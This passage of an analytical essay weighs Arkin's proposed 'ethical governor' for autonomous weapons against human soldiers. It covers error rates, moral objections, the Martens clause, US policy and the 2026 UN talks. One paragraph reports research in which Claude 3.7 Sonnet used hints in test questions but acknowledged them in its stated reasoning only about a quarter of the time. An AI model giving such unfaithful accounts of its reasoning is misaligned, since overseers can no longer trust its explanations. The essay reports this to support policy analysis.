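| Unclear orders | Staff may translate an unclear order into a wrong rule |
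| Pressure for a high body count | Commanders may lower the certainty threshold or raise the limit on civilian harm |

Arkin also lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, including genocide, punishment and looting. He points out that these ways of thinking are alien to artificial intelligence. But many of the worst killings are policies that leaders choose and others carry out, and a robot can carry out such a policy without sharing the thinking behind it.

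One of Arkin's better arguments is that robots can be more cautious than soldiers because they need not protect themselves. But an army decides how much a robot's survival is worth. If the robot costs millions, or the enemy could capture it and study its software, commanders may want it to shoot first.

Remote piloting already removes the danger to the person who fires, but it has not ended wrongful strikes. In February 2010, American helicopters attacked a convoy in the Afghan province of Uruzgan and killed at least 15 civilians. Investigators blamed the crew of a Predator drone, who had watched the vehicles from a base in Nevada and played down signs that children were present. The crew were in no danger, although they were trying to protect American troops on the ground. Arkin cites press reports of the case as an example of human failure, and it supports his point about scenario fulfilment,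 but it also shows that removing fear for one's own life is not enough to prevent such errors.

Arkin warns that distance lets people kill without regret, because they can pretend that their targets aren't human, and he thinks this will make atrocities harder to reduce. This warning is in tension with his case for robots, which feel no regret at any distance. He could answer that people need regret because they are tempted to break rules, while a robot just applies them, but that answer works only in situations the rules cover.

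Two disasters show that both people and machines can misperceive a target. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Arkin cites the case as an example of scenario fulfilment, in which people interpret information to fit what they expect. A machine acting on the recorded data might have held fire. But when a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British jet in 2003, the machine had misidentified the aircraft.

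A robot could report violations without a weapon or the authority to fire. This could help a great deal, because so few troops said they would report a comrade. But body cameras, or an unarmed drone that recorded every patrol, could do the same job. In each case the army itself would receive the report, and soldiers who disliked being watched might leave the device behind.

### Errors that repeat across a fleet

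Robots remove human causes of error, but they can still fail for mechanical reasons, sometimes in stranger ways. Sharkey writes that a machine "can go really wrong in a way that no human ever would". An exhausted soldier might mistake a farmer for a fighter, but he wouldn't fail to notice a somersaulting man, as the detector did in DARPA's test with the Marines.

Machines that run the same software also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 soldiers on different patrols each meet farmers carrying irrigation pipes, and each soldier independently has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking the pipes for rocket launchers and firing. On average, one of them will fire. If 100 drones in the same situations share one recognition system, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it treats pipes as launchers, the average is again one wrongful attack, but there is a 99 per cent chance of none and a 1 per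 cent chance of 100.

Real drones would see the pipes from different angles and in different light, so their errors would not match perfectly. But the Patriot system shows that the danger is real. Less than two weeks after the loss of the British jet, the system again misidentified an aircraft as a missile, and Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

An advantage of shared software is that engineers can correct a known error in every drone at once, whereas an army has to teach each new soldier the same lesson. The benefit depends on how quickly someone notices the error. If investigators take a month to establish that the first victims were farmers rather than fighters, the whole fleet may repeat the error in the meantime.

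Sharkey wrote in 2012 that no research showed robots could ever apply distinction as well as soldiers do. He was right that Arkin's governor left distinction to others. But he went too far in writing that Arkin was doing no research on proportionality, since the prototype at least had a method for limiting civilian harm.

### Refusing unlawful orders

Soldiers sometimes prevent violations. During the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American troops murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the troops and a group of civilians. He told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the group, and arranged for other helicopters to fly the villagers out. He then reported the killing to his superiors.

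A fair comparison of robots and soldiers has to count the violations that soldiers refuse to commit or stop others from committing, but surveys measure these poorly. Of the 397 soldiers whom Warner and colleagues surveyed before the training, 5 per cent said they had stopped a comrade from mistreating a noncombatant, and 6 per cent admitted hitting or kicking one.

Most respondents in Arkin's opinion survey thought a robot should be able to refuse an order it finds unethical. Arkin takes this to mean that they may care more about a robot behaving ethically than about it staying under human control. The governor already refuses orders in a limited sense when it blocks a strike.

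A robot's refusal could be more dependable than a soldier's. Most of the troops at My Lai did not refuse, and a robot with a correct rule and correct information would not yield to pressure from officers or other soldiers. But it would refuse only what its rules forbade. If a commander labelled everyone in a village as an enemy fighter, the governor would not block an attack, while a soldier there could see that some of them were children.

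A large massacre by soldiers needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse, warn the victims or talk to a journalist afterwards. With autonomous weapons, the same killing might need only the few people who control the weapons' rules and launch.

### Which soldier to compare with the robot

Arkin claims that robots can do better than soldiers are "capable" of doing, but his evidence does not fully support this. The 2006 survey describes how soldiers behaved with the training they had, and soldiers can improve. Sharkey argues that armies should find out where soldiers' ethical reasoning fails, then train and monitor them better and hold them more accountable, before spending money on what he calls "hopeware".

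Warner and colleagues tested one such programme. Officers in a combat brigade in Iraq led discussions of 60 to 90 minutes with the soldiers directly under them, using clips from war films such as *Platoon*. The researchers then compared a random sample of soldiers from the brigade, about three months after the training, with a sample surveyed before it:

| Answer | Before training (397 soldiers) | After training (421 soldiers) |
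|---|---|---|
| Had damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Had hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

The fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance. The other changes are too large to be chance, but the researchers did not assign soldiers to training at random, and some soldiers may have learned which answers their officers wanted. However, the second group had seen more of several kinds of combat, which should have made their conduct worse. If the answers are accurate, a robot that halved the original rate of property damage would still have done worse than soldiers did after an hour or so of discussion.

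If a drone with a thermal camera makes fewer mistakes than an infantryman without one, the difference may be due to the camera. A remote pilot could use the same camera and receive the governor's warnings, because the governor can run its checks even when a human makes the final decision. Arkin's project aimed in part to warn commanders in the field about the ethical consequences of their actions.

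Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers measured unlawful attacks per 1,000 decisions about whether to fire:

| Who decides | Unlawful attacks |
|---|---|
| Soldier on patrol | 4 |
| Remote pilot with the drone's sensors | 2 |
| Remote pilot with the same sensors and the governor's warnings | 1 |
| Autonomous drone with a governor | 1.5 |

The whole table supports giving the warnings to a pilot, although someone who compared only the first and last rows would conclude that the army should let the drone decide.

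Real results might differ. The experiments by Holbrook and colleagues showed that people often abandon correct judgements when a machine disagrees, so a pilot with unreliable warnings could do worse than one with none. A pilot also can't control the drone if the enemy has jammed the radio link. The alternative to an autonomous drone might then be no attack or an artillery barrage, and the drone could easily be worse than no attack but better than artillery.

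### How a lower rate can cause more harm

The last step of Arkin's argument, from fewer violations per attack to fewer deaths, holds only if the number of attacks doesn't rise too much. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 strikes and cause an average of 0.2 unlawful civilian casualties in each, for a total of 20. If robots halve the average to 0.1 but the army carries out 300 strikes, the total rises to 30. The robots would cause fewer unlawful casualties in total only if the army carried out fewer than 200 strikes.

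There are good reasons to expect more strikes. In the 2017 UNODA volume, Arkin lists the military's reasons for wanting robots, including needing fewer soldiers for a mission and fighting over larger areas. Elsewhere he mentions faster attacks and machines that can stay over an area longer. Each of these tends to increase the number of targets an army can attack, as targeting software did in Gaza.

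Arkin himself cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim, based on interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, that only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions during an engagement although 80 per cent had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned Marshall's figures, but if he was even roughly right, many soldiers hold back when the law would let them shoot, and robots that attack whenever their rules permit would remove that restraint.

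More strikes can still mean fewer unlawful casualties if they replace something more destructive. Suppose the 300 robot strikes replace both the 100 strikes by soldiers and 40 artillery barrages that would each have caused one unlawful casualty. Unlawful casualties then fall from 60 to 30. A fair comparison therefore has to cover a whole campaign, including the weapons the robots replaced and the attacks that nobody would otherwise have made. It should also count civilians who die in lawful strikes, since a governor permits some of those deaths and their number will rise with the number of attacks.

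### What evidence would settle the claim

Neither the Georgia Tech simulations nor the army's surveys compared robots with soldiers. In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin accepts that the claim that robots could fight more lawfully may be false. He writes that governments should ban the technology if it can't reduce collateral damage, and that further research is needed to find out whether it can.

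A direct test would give the same cases to an autonomous system, ordinary soldiers, trained soldiers, and remote pilots with and without the governor's warnings. Military lawyers would decide beforehand which attacks were lawful. People who had not built the system would write the cases, mixing lawful targets with surrenders, wounded soldiers, missing map data and deception.

Such a test would have to be large. If one group makes two unlawful attacks per 1,000 decisions and another makes one, researchers would need about 23,500 decisions from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Repeating similar scenes would not help much, because a robot that handles one correctly will probably do the same with near copies. DARPA has a programme to develop ways of measuring how well autonomous weapons handle ethically difficult situations, which might supply part of the method.

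Even in a large simulation, volunteers wouldn't fear death or have just lost a friend, so they would probably behave better than soldiers in battle. The robot would have an unfair advantage if its test images were cleaner than those from a real front. Researchers would therefore also need records from actual fighting.

Field records rarely allow a comparison between robots and soldiers. UN human rights monitors reported that in January 2025 short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine than any other weapon. But people steer most such drones by live video, and a count by type of weapon does not show whether a pilot or software chose the target. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many drones attacked and how many hit only soldiers.

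To calculate how often robots and soldiers attack unlawfully, an army would have to record every attack, whether software or a person selected the target, what information was available and who was later found dead. It would also have to record the attacks that pilots, soldiers and ethical governors called off. Independent investigators would need access to these records, because an army that wants to keep a weapon has a reason to count the people the weapon kills as fighters.

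## Moral objections to machines that obey the law

Some critics would object to using robots with governors even if those records showed that the robots never attacked unlawfully. In a 2013 United Nations report, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked whether it is "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill". If it is, he wrote, no other consideration can justify these weapons, however well they perform.

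His question covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians. A perfect governor would never attack anyone the law protects, so the critics have to explain why it is wrong for a machine to kill a lawful target when a soldier could kill the same person with the same missile.

### Dignity and respect

The argument from dignity has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Killing a person is permissible only if someone has considered what taking that life means and judged it justified.
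2. A machine cannot do this, because it does not understand life or death.
3. When an autonomous weapon picks a target, no person has made that judgement about the target.
4. The killing is therefore wrong, even if the laws of war permit it.

Heyns supports the first premise with examples of other grave decisions. Courts do not let machines try defendants, although sports officials let machines call the lines, and legal systems avoid trying people in their absence. He wants a human being to decide on lethal force and to bear the moral burden of each death, even in war.

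The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, demands an informed and considered human decision in every use of lethal force. He bases this partly on the right to due process, which he describes as a right to question whether a rule fits one's case and to appeal to human understanding. That is a weak basis on a battlefield, where an enemy rifleman gets no hearing before a soldier shoots him. Asaro's better argument is that the laws of war require combatants to think about the loss of life their actions may cause, rather than calculate a formula.

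Asaro's principle requires a person with time to deliberate, proper training and enough information, not just someone to press a button. Without these, someone who approves a stream of targets on a screen may be "no better than an automaton". The checks of a few seconds that officers reportedly made in Gaza would therefore also violate the principle.

An obvious reply is that armies already kill this way. An artillery crew shelling a map reference 20 kilometres away never considers the individuals there, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If the first premise requires someone to consider each victim, it implies that much of ordinary warfare is wrong too. If it requires only that someone consider the attack as a whole, a commander who sends out a drone can satisfy it.

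Heyns writes that landmines were banned partly because they lack human judgement. But the 1997 treaty covers only anti-personnel mines, and its campaigners mainly cited the civilians whom mines go on maiming for years after a war ends. Armies may still lay anti-vehicle mines, which kill crews whom nobody has chosen to target.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, accepts much of this reply and tries to rescue the argument. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that people must treat even their enemies in war as persons. A soldier who attacks a man because he is a combatant, and would hold fire if he were a civilian, recognises something about him that matters morally. Nobody has that relationship with the victim if the robot itself does the killing, but if the robot is a tool, the officer who launched it does. Sparrow sees no reason why the officer must know who the victims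 will be, since an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know either.

Sparrow suspects that at least some planned weapons are only tools, so he adds a second argument that also covers tools. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead person no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. What counts as mutilation depends partly on convention, but the duty to respect the dead is much less open to revision. Sparrow thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin, and that this shared feeling is enough to justify a ban.

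Sparrow concedes that this makes the case weaker than critics of the weapons would like. A convention can also change. If both sides in a long war used autonomous weapons, soldiers might come to regard them much as they regard artillery, and by Sparrow's account using them would then express less contempt.

Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones does not exist. They added that if an army could permissibly send soldiers but would expect to kill fewer civilians by sending robots, sending the robots is compatible with respect.

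Civilians in a war zone may well prefer less dangerous robots to soldiers, since they probably care more about surviving than about who or what is shooting. Sparrow answers that this preference is not real consent, because people who must choose between the two have not agreed to either, and may have done nothing to bring the war about. He is right that their preference cannot justify the attack, but it is a good reason to use the robots if the attack is going to happen anyway.

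Recent versions of the argument rely on the second premise. In January 2025 the Vatican's document on artificial intelligence, *Antiqua et Nova*, objected that these weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgement. Human Rights Watch objected the same year that they would kill without the human capacity to understand or respect the value of a life. Both are right about the machines, but a howitzer lacks these capacities too. The lack matters only when the machine takes over a decision that a person would otherwise have made. This happens when a drone replaces a pilot watching live video, but not when it replaces an artillery barrage, because nobody was choosing individual victims before.

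Amanda Sharkey (2018) reached a similar conclusion after reviewing the debate in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*. She found that autonomous weapons offend dignity in several senses, but that other weapons and technologies do too, and she advised critics not to rely on dignity alone.

### Acting for the right reasons

Jenkins and Purves had themselves argued against autonomous weapons a year before their reply to Sparrow. *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) makes two objections, one of which is that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes do wrong. This objection applies even to a governor that enforces the law perfectly, because the law permits some attacks that a decent person would refuse to make.

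The other objection would apply even to a machine that always made the morally correct choice:

1. Whoever decides to kill someone in war should do so for the right reasons, such as the threat that person poses to others.
2. A machine does not act for reasons at all.
3. When an autonomous weapon decides to kill, it therefore does not do so for the right reasons.
4. There is always a moral objection to letting it decide, although other considerations may outweigh the objection.

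Purves and colleagues support the first premise with two imagined soldiers. One hates the enemy's race and enlists to kill its members, but he obeys the laws of war. The other is a sociopath who also obeys them, although moral reasons mean nothing to him. Many people would be uneasy about an army that sent either man, even if a decent soldier would have killed the same people. A robot resembles the sociopath. Purves and colleagues accept that some sociopaths will slip into any army, but they distinguish this from a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight.

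The sociopath may be unsettling partly because readers suspect he will break the rules once nobody is watching. The example assumes he won't, but they may find that hard to believe. Nobody needs to suspect a robot of hidden motives, so the example probably overstates the objection to robots. The racist soldier is an even poorer comparison because he has bad reasons, while the robot has none.

A defender of the governor can also argue that the reasons for an attack come from the commander. A commander might order attacks on convoys to stop an offensive, and the governor permits attacks only on kinds of target that someone has ordered. The commander therefore has a reason to attack that kind of target, though not the particular truck. An artillery officer's reasons are just as general, and few people think this makes artillery wrong in itself.

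Purves and colleagues' discussion of landmines shows how limited their conclusion is. They accept that a "smart" mine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only the smart mine would choose whom to kill. They also accept that it would be morally better in another respect, because it would spare civilians. If the objection is too weak to make an army prefer the ordinary mine, a modest reduction in civilian deaths might outweigh the objection for drones too.

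Language models complicate the second premise because they can explain a decision in moral terms, but the reasons they give may not be what produced the decision. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers into test questions and checked whether models that used a hint admitted it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only about 25 per cent of the time. A governor built on such a model could give an excellent reason for a strike it had approved for some other cause. Soldiers at least have reasons, though they also misreport them, sometimes sincerely.

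### Who decides what counts as ethical

Andreas Matthias, who coined the term "responsibility gap", directed another objection at Arkin's design itself. In a 2011 paper he asked whether the concept of an ethical governor is philosophically sound, and argued that it is not. His two main points, that checking rules is not moral judgement and that the weapon's owner controls what counts as ethical, fit into one argument:

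1. Moral judgement includes asking whether a rule is right, and refusing to follow it if it is wrong.
2. The governor only compares proposed strikes with rules that people have given it.
3. The army that owns the weapon chooses those rules, decides how to encode them and can change them.
4. The governor therefore enforces its owner's decisions, and calling it ethical gives those decisions a moral authority they may not deserve.

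In a related criticism, Sparrow argues that the governor presupposes that ethics is a system of clear rules, with clear priorities when they conflict. In his view, ethics depends on what actions mean. Deciding whether a killing is murder requires concepts such as intention, rights and legitimacy, and even a list of rules that classified every case correctly would not explain why murder is a great evil.

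Arkin and colleagues openly describe the governor as restricting a robot to "predefined social norms", and they want robots to adhere to moral standards "however defined". The robot's conduct therefore depends on who defines those standards. In October 2023, a single Israeli order changed the number of civilian deaths officers could approve, and a governor using a table of acceptable harm would have enforced the new number as readily as the old one.

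The reply to the third premise is that no army writes the laws of war by itself. States negotiated them over more than a century, and an army's rules of engagement cannot override them. But the army controls how the rules are translated into software, so it has room to loosen them. Other industries have dealt with the same conflict of interest. In Europe, authorised workshops calibrate and seal the tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours, so that haulage companies can't quietly adjust them. Outside inspectors could likewise seal a governor's prohibitions and its limits on civilian harm. Armies would probably resist, since the inspectors would learn how much civilian harm the armies are prepared to cause.

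Sealing the rules would not answer the first premise, because the governor still couldn't question them. Arkin can reply that it doesn't need to, because people exercised moral judgement when they wrote the rules and again when they launched the mission. That reply works for situations those people foresaw. In other situations, Matthias has identified a real loss, though only if the soldier whom the robot replaces would have questioned the rule. His objection to the name "ethical governor", which Noel Sharkey shared, is stronger, since "compliance governor" would be more accurate.

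### A missile-defence gun and a sleeping conscript

Two cases show where these arguments apply. The first is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American and British warships that can track and shoot at incoming missiles without a separate order for each burst. A land version protects bases from rockets and mortar shells.

In the second case, a drone with a perfect governor has orders to attack enemy soldiers in an approved zone. It finds a conscript asleep under a tree, alone and several kilometres from the fighting. He is a lawful target, so the drone kills him. A soldier who came across him might have shot him, captured him or walked away.

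| Objection | The gun shoots down a rocket | The drone kills the conscript |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Does not apply, because nobody dies | Applies, because nobody considered his life |
| Right reasons | Does not apply, because nobody decides to kill | Applies, although the commander had reasons for ordering attacks on soldiers |
| Owner's control of the rules | Hardly matters, because few people would dispute the rule | Matters, because the owner decided that soldiers like him should be targets |

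The gun doesn't understand what it is doing any more than the drone does, so a lack of understanding cannot be what makes a weapon wrong. The relevant difference is that the drone kills people. But the gun can also hit a crewed aircraft, and Asaro's principle would then require a considered human decision. A ship's crew may have only seconds to make one. Sailors may die if the crew waits, but a crew that approves the shot at once has hardly considered it. The crew can do most of the considering beforehand, when deciding whether to switch on the automatic mode with airliners nearby.

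The objection in the conscript's case concerns mercy. Heyns writes that soldiers are capable of depravity but also of "grace and compassion", and that machines built only to meet the legal minimum could never exceed it. When the drone killed the conscript, he lost the chance that a soldier would let him live, though he had no legal right to mercy.

An army could give a sleeping conscript a better chance of survival by adding a rule that robots must not attack sleeping soldiers far from the front. The rule would protect him more reliably than a soldier's mercy. Armies seem unlikely to adopt it, because a general who signed it would be openly sparing enemies who might fight the next day. Soldiers can show mercy partly because nobody has to make it policy. Robots might therefore remove a form of mercy that armies tolerate but are unlikely to order.

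The critics' best case rests on soldiers' mercy, but soldiers' emotions also lead to cruelty. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* suggests that if machines make war less cruel, it is reasonable to ask whether "dehumanizing" war is bad. A critic could answer that removing the cruelty might also remove the mercy.

### The Martens clause

Critics who want to call a weapon unlawful even though it obeys every specific rule need a more general rule, and they usually turn to the Martens clause. Friedrich Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer, proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where delegates could not agree on the status of civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. Under the modern version, in Article 1 of Additional Protocol I, civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by principles derived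 from custom, "from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience".

Critics of autonomous weapons appeal to both standards. Heyns reads the principle of humanity as a reason to keep people in the decision, and warns that "taking humans out of the loop also risks taking humanity out of the loop". Campaigners add that widespread revulsion at such weapons is evidence of the public conscience. The clause helps critics because it gives moral objections legal weight before states have agreed on a ban. They can cite the American military tribunal that tried executives of the arms maker Krupp in 1948, which called the clause "much more than a pious declaration".

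Defenders of the weapons make two replies. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in 2013 that the clause fills gaps where no treaty law applies, and that the Protocol already contains rules on weapons, including bans on indiscriminate attacks and unnecessary suffering. On this reading, the clause does not prohibit an autonomous weapon that satisfies those rules. The other reply is that if the robots would kill fewer civilians, the principle of humanity is a reason to use them. Heyns himself notes that armies could then be obliged to use them, much as some human rights groups have argued that armies with precision bombs should use those.

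The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has not settled the matter. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, it called the Martens Clause an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology, but it found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in treaties or custom. If the clause did not outlaw nuclear weapons, it is unlikely to outlaw autonomous ones without a treaty. It may still influence how lawyers interpret vague rules, and it gives states a reason to negotiate new ones.

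Public conscience is also hard to measure. In an Ipsos survey published in 2021, 61 per cent of respondents in 28 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons, about the same share as in Arkin's earlier survey. But the political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became more supportive if they read that other countries were developing such weapons or that the weapons would protect their own troops. Answers to a one-line survey question are first reactions, and they may change if a country is threatened with invasion.

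By the 2000s most states had accepted the ban on anti-personnel mines, and campaigners could reasonably claim that public conscience had condemned a weapon that kills without human judgement. Between December 2025 and February 2026, five countries that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) left the treaty because they wanted the option of using mines to defend themselves. Their governments had no new evidence that mines were less dangerous to civilians, but decided that the threat of invasion mattered more. They might reason the same way about autonomous weapons.

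## What governments and armed forces require of autonomous weapons

No treaty requires armed robots to have anything like Arkin's governor, and no army has publicly described a weapon in service that contains one. Governments with rules for these weapons mostly place duties on the people who design, approve and launch them. The best-known national rules are those of the United States.

### The American directive

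Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The department issued it in November 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define "appropriate". American officials told the treaty talks in 2018 that the right level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that judgement does not require manual control. A commander can exercise judgement by studying the area, choosing the weapon and ordering the launch. The weapon may then pick its own targets. The directive therefore neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each strike.

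It does make them harder to build and field than other weapons:

1. Before formal development starts, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project.
2. Lawyers review the weapon before development and again before it enters service.
3. Engineers test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat the system.
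4. A similar group of senior officials must approve the weapon again before troops receive it.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, including supervised systems, such as the Phalanx gun, that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks. The 2023 version added an exemption for supervised systems that protect drones by attacking equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

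One of the directive's requirements applies to the weapon itself, which must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring an ethical governor. It limits where and when the weapon may fire, but it does not require the weapon to check for a hospital beside the target, a check the commander has to make before launch.

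Governors and weapons reviews catch different errors. A governor checks every proposed strike but relies on the recognition system to identify targets correctly. Reviewers never see individual strikes, but they can reject a drone whose detector mistakes irrigation pipes for rocket launchers. A sensible army would want both, since a weapon could pass its tests and still encounter an unmapped clinic.

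The department can change the directive without a vote in Congress, but a law passed in December 2023 requires the defense secretary to report any change to Congress within 30 days. In a working paper on target selection, Sari (2026) still cites the January 2023 version and points out that it defines an operator as a person, so software cannot fill that role.

### Measuring how hard a decision is

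Neither the directive nor Arkin's design includes a way to measure how ethically difficult a mission is. The US military's research agency, DARPA, started a programme to develop one, called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). It aims to rate both the difficulty of a situation and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. DARPA says the programme will build neither weapons nor the software that controls them.

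In December 2024 the agency named seven contractors for ASIMOV, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales. Another contractor, CoVar, planned to represent each scenario and the commander's intent as a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts that software can compare and score. The announcement contained no results, such as difficulty ratings for scenarios or readiness scores for systems, so ASIMOV's existence is not evidence that an ethical test for weapons works.

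A scale of this kind could still make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more definite. An army might let a drone attack tanks in an empty desert on its own, require a remote pilot's approval near a village and forbid autonomous attacks in a city. But the rating would need to change during the mission, because a family may drive into the desert. Somebody would also have to decide what makes a case hard. A system could score well on a benchmark that left out funerals and still fail when it encountered one.

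### What weapons in service contain

Autonomous functions are common in older weapons. In the 2017 UNODA volume, Arkin cites a count of at least 30 countries that had or were developing systems in which a person is in charge but does not directly supervise each shot.

Several weapons and command systems carry out some of the governor's checks. Britain's Brimstone missile can search for armoured vehicles with its own radar, and the launch crew can set it to start searching only beyond a certain point and to destroy itself if it finds no suitable target. AFATDS, the US Army's artillery software, compares requested strikes with no-fire areas and the commander's priorities, then flags conflicts for an operator. It is more like a governor than Brimstone is because it checks strikes proposed from outside the system, but one person proposes the strike and another decides how to respond to the warning.

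Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School built software for unmanned submarines that is closer to Arkin's design. According to Arkin, it checks a mission's constraints while the vehicle carries out the mission, so that it can prevent violations. The researchers tested it on search missions in which the vehicle had to stay out of forbidden areas, a constraint that is much easier to check than a person's status.

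Secrecy makes it hard to say more about recent weapons. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns for new rules, acknowledged that few accounts of autonomous weapons in combat had been independently verified. Anews reported in November 2026 that public information still did not always show how much people were involved in individual attacks. An army could have fielded a governor without announcing it, but it would have reason to publicise one, since critics have asked for more than a decade how such weapons could obey the law.

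### A supplier's refusal

Companies that supply software can also set limits. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose Claude models the department was using on classified networks, refused to drop its exclusions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic argued that the best AI models were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. It did not object to such weapons in principle and offered to help research ways to make them more reliable. The department replied that it did not want to use AI for either purpose, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the department could carry out.

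On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in California blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a similar designation under another law, so the company remained shut out of Pentagon contracts while that case continued. The rulings concerned retaliation and the government's purchasing powers, and did not settle when a machine may choose targets.

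OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of the deadline. The wording it published, which cites Directive 3000.09, bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. But the directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike, so an autonomous weapon that had passed the reviews could satisfy this clause. OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud, which would keep them off a drone that had lost its link. This barrier is stronger because it doesn't depend on what "human control" means.

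A supplier's contract can prohibit a use entirely, whereas an ethical governor only limits it. But the supplier may not know what an army does with its software on a classified network, and the army can choose another supplier.

### Ban, moratorium or existing law

In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch called for a treaty to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. It considered Arkin's governor and did not think it would solve the problem. Human Rights Watch (2021) called more specifically for a ban on systems that by their nature lack meaningful human control, a ban on those that target people, and obligations to keep all others under such control. Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition to which it belongs, takes a similar position.

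The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law by hitting civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It adds that armed groups and police forces might acquire such weapons.

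The ICRC would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships, which remain military however they are used. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning, but it may be full of commuters by the time the weapon arrives. Under these rules, Arkin's drone could not have proposed an attack on the soldiers in the cemetery, so they would not have needed a rule about landmarks to protect them.

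The United States has long held that the existing laws of war are adequate because they apply to every weapon, and it repeats this view in a submission to the treaty talks. This position has a sound basis, since an army that sends a drone to kill civilians commits a crime under present law. But it relies on each state to examine its own weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to review new weapons, yet few publish anything about how they do so.

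Russia makes an argument much like Arkin's. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons could offer big advantages for humanitarian law, but he gave no evidence for this. He also said that states should choose their own methods of human control. The automatic transcript is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Arkin has preferred a moratorium to a ban. He argued in 2013 that a ban would end research that might save civilians, and that armies should not deploy the weapons until the research had shown whether robots could meet the required standard. In 2019 he joined Stuart Russell, Paul Scharre and others in proposing a time-limited moratorium on weapons that target people, with possible exceptions. The group included both supporters and opponents of a ban, which suggests a pause is easier to agree on.

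A moratorium needs a test for ending it. Without a test, a state could announce that its robots were good enough, or opponents could extend the pause forever. The moratorium would also have to allow enough development to produce a system worth testing, and a state that had built one could field it quickly once the moratorium lapsed. A ban avoids these difficulties but would also exclude a weapon that actually spared civilians. The objection that killing by machine violates human dignity would still be a reason to ban such a weapon.

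### The text of September 2026

States discuss these positions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations on binding rules in 2021. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding.

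The experts adopted their report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026. The talks ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had suggested that they "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice of keeping the official date when talks run past midnight.

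The text describes the weapons it covers by what they can do. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to the United Nations transcript of the final session, the chair recorded that the purpose a weapon was designed for makes no difference. He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets" chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack.

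The exception could apply if officers identify a particular enemy formation and send a missile at it. The definition covers a drone told to attack any convoy it finds, because the drone chooses its targets within that category. It therefore covers Arkin's prototype, which is ordered to attack enemy convoys, but it might not cover a guided missile with Galliott and Scholz's minimal filter.

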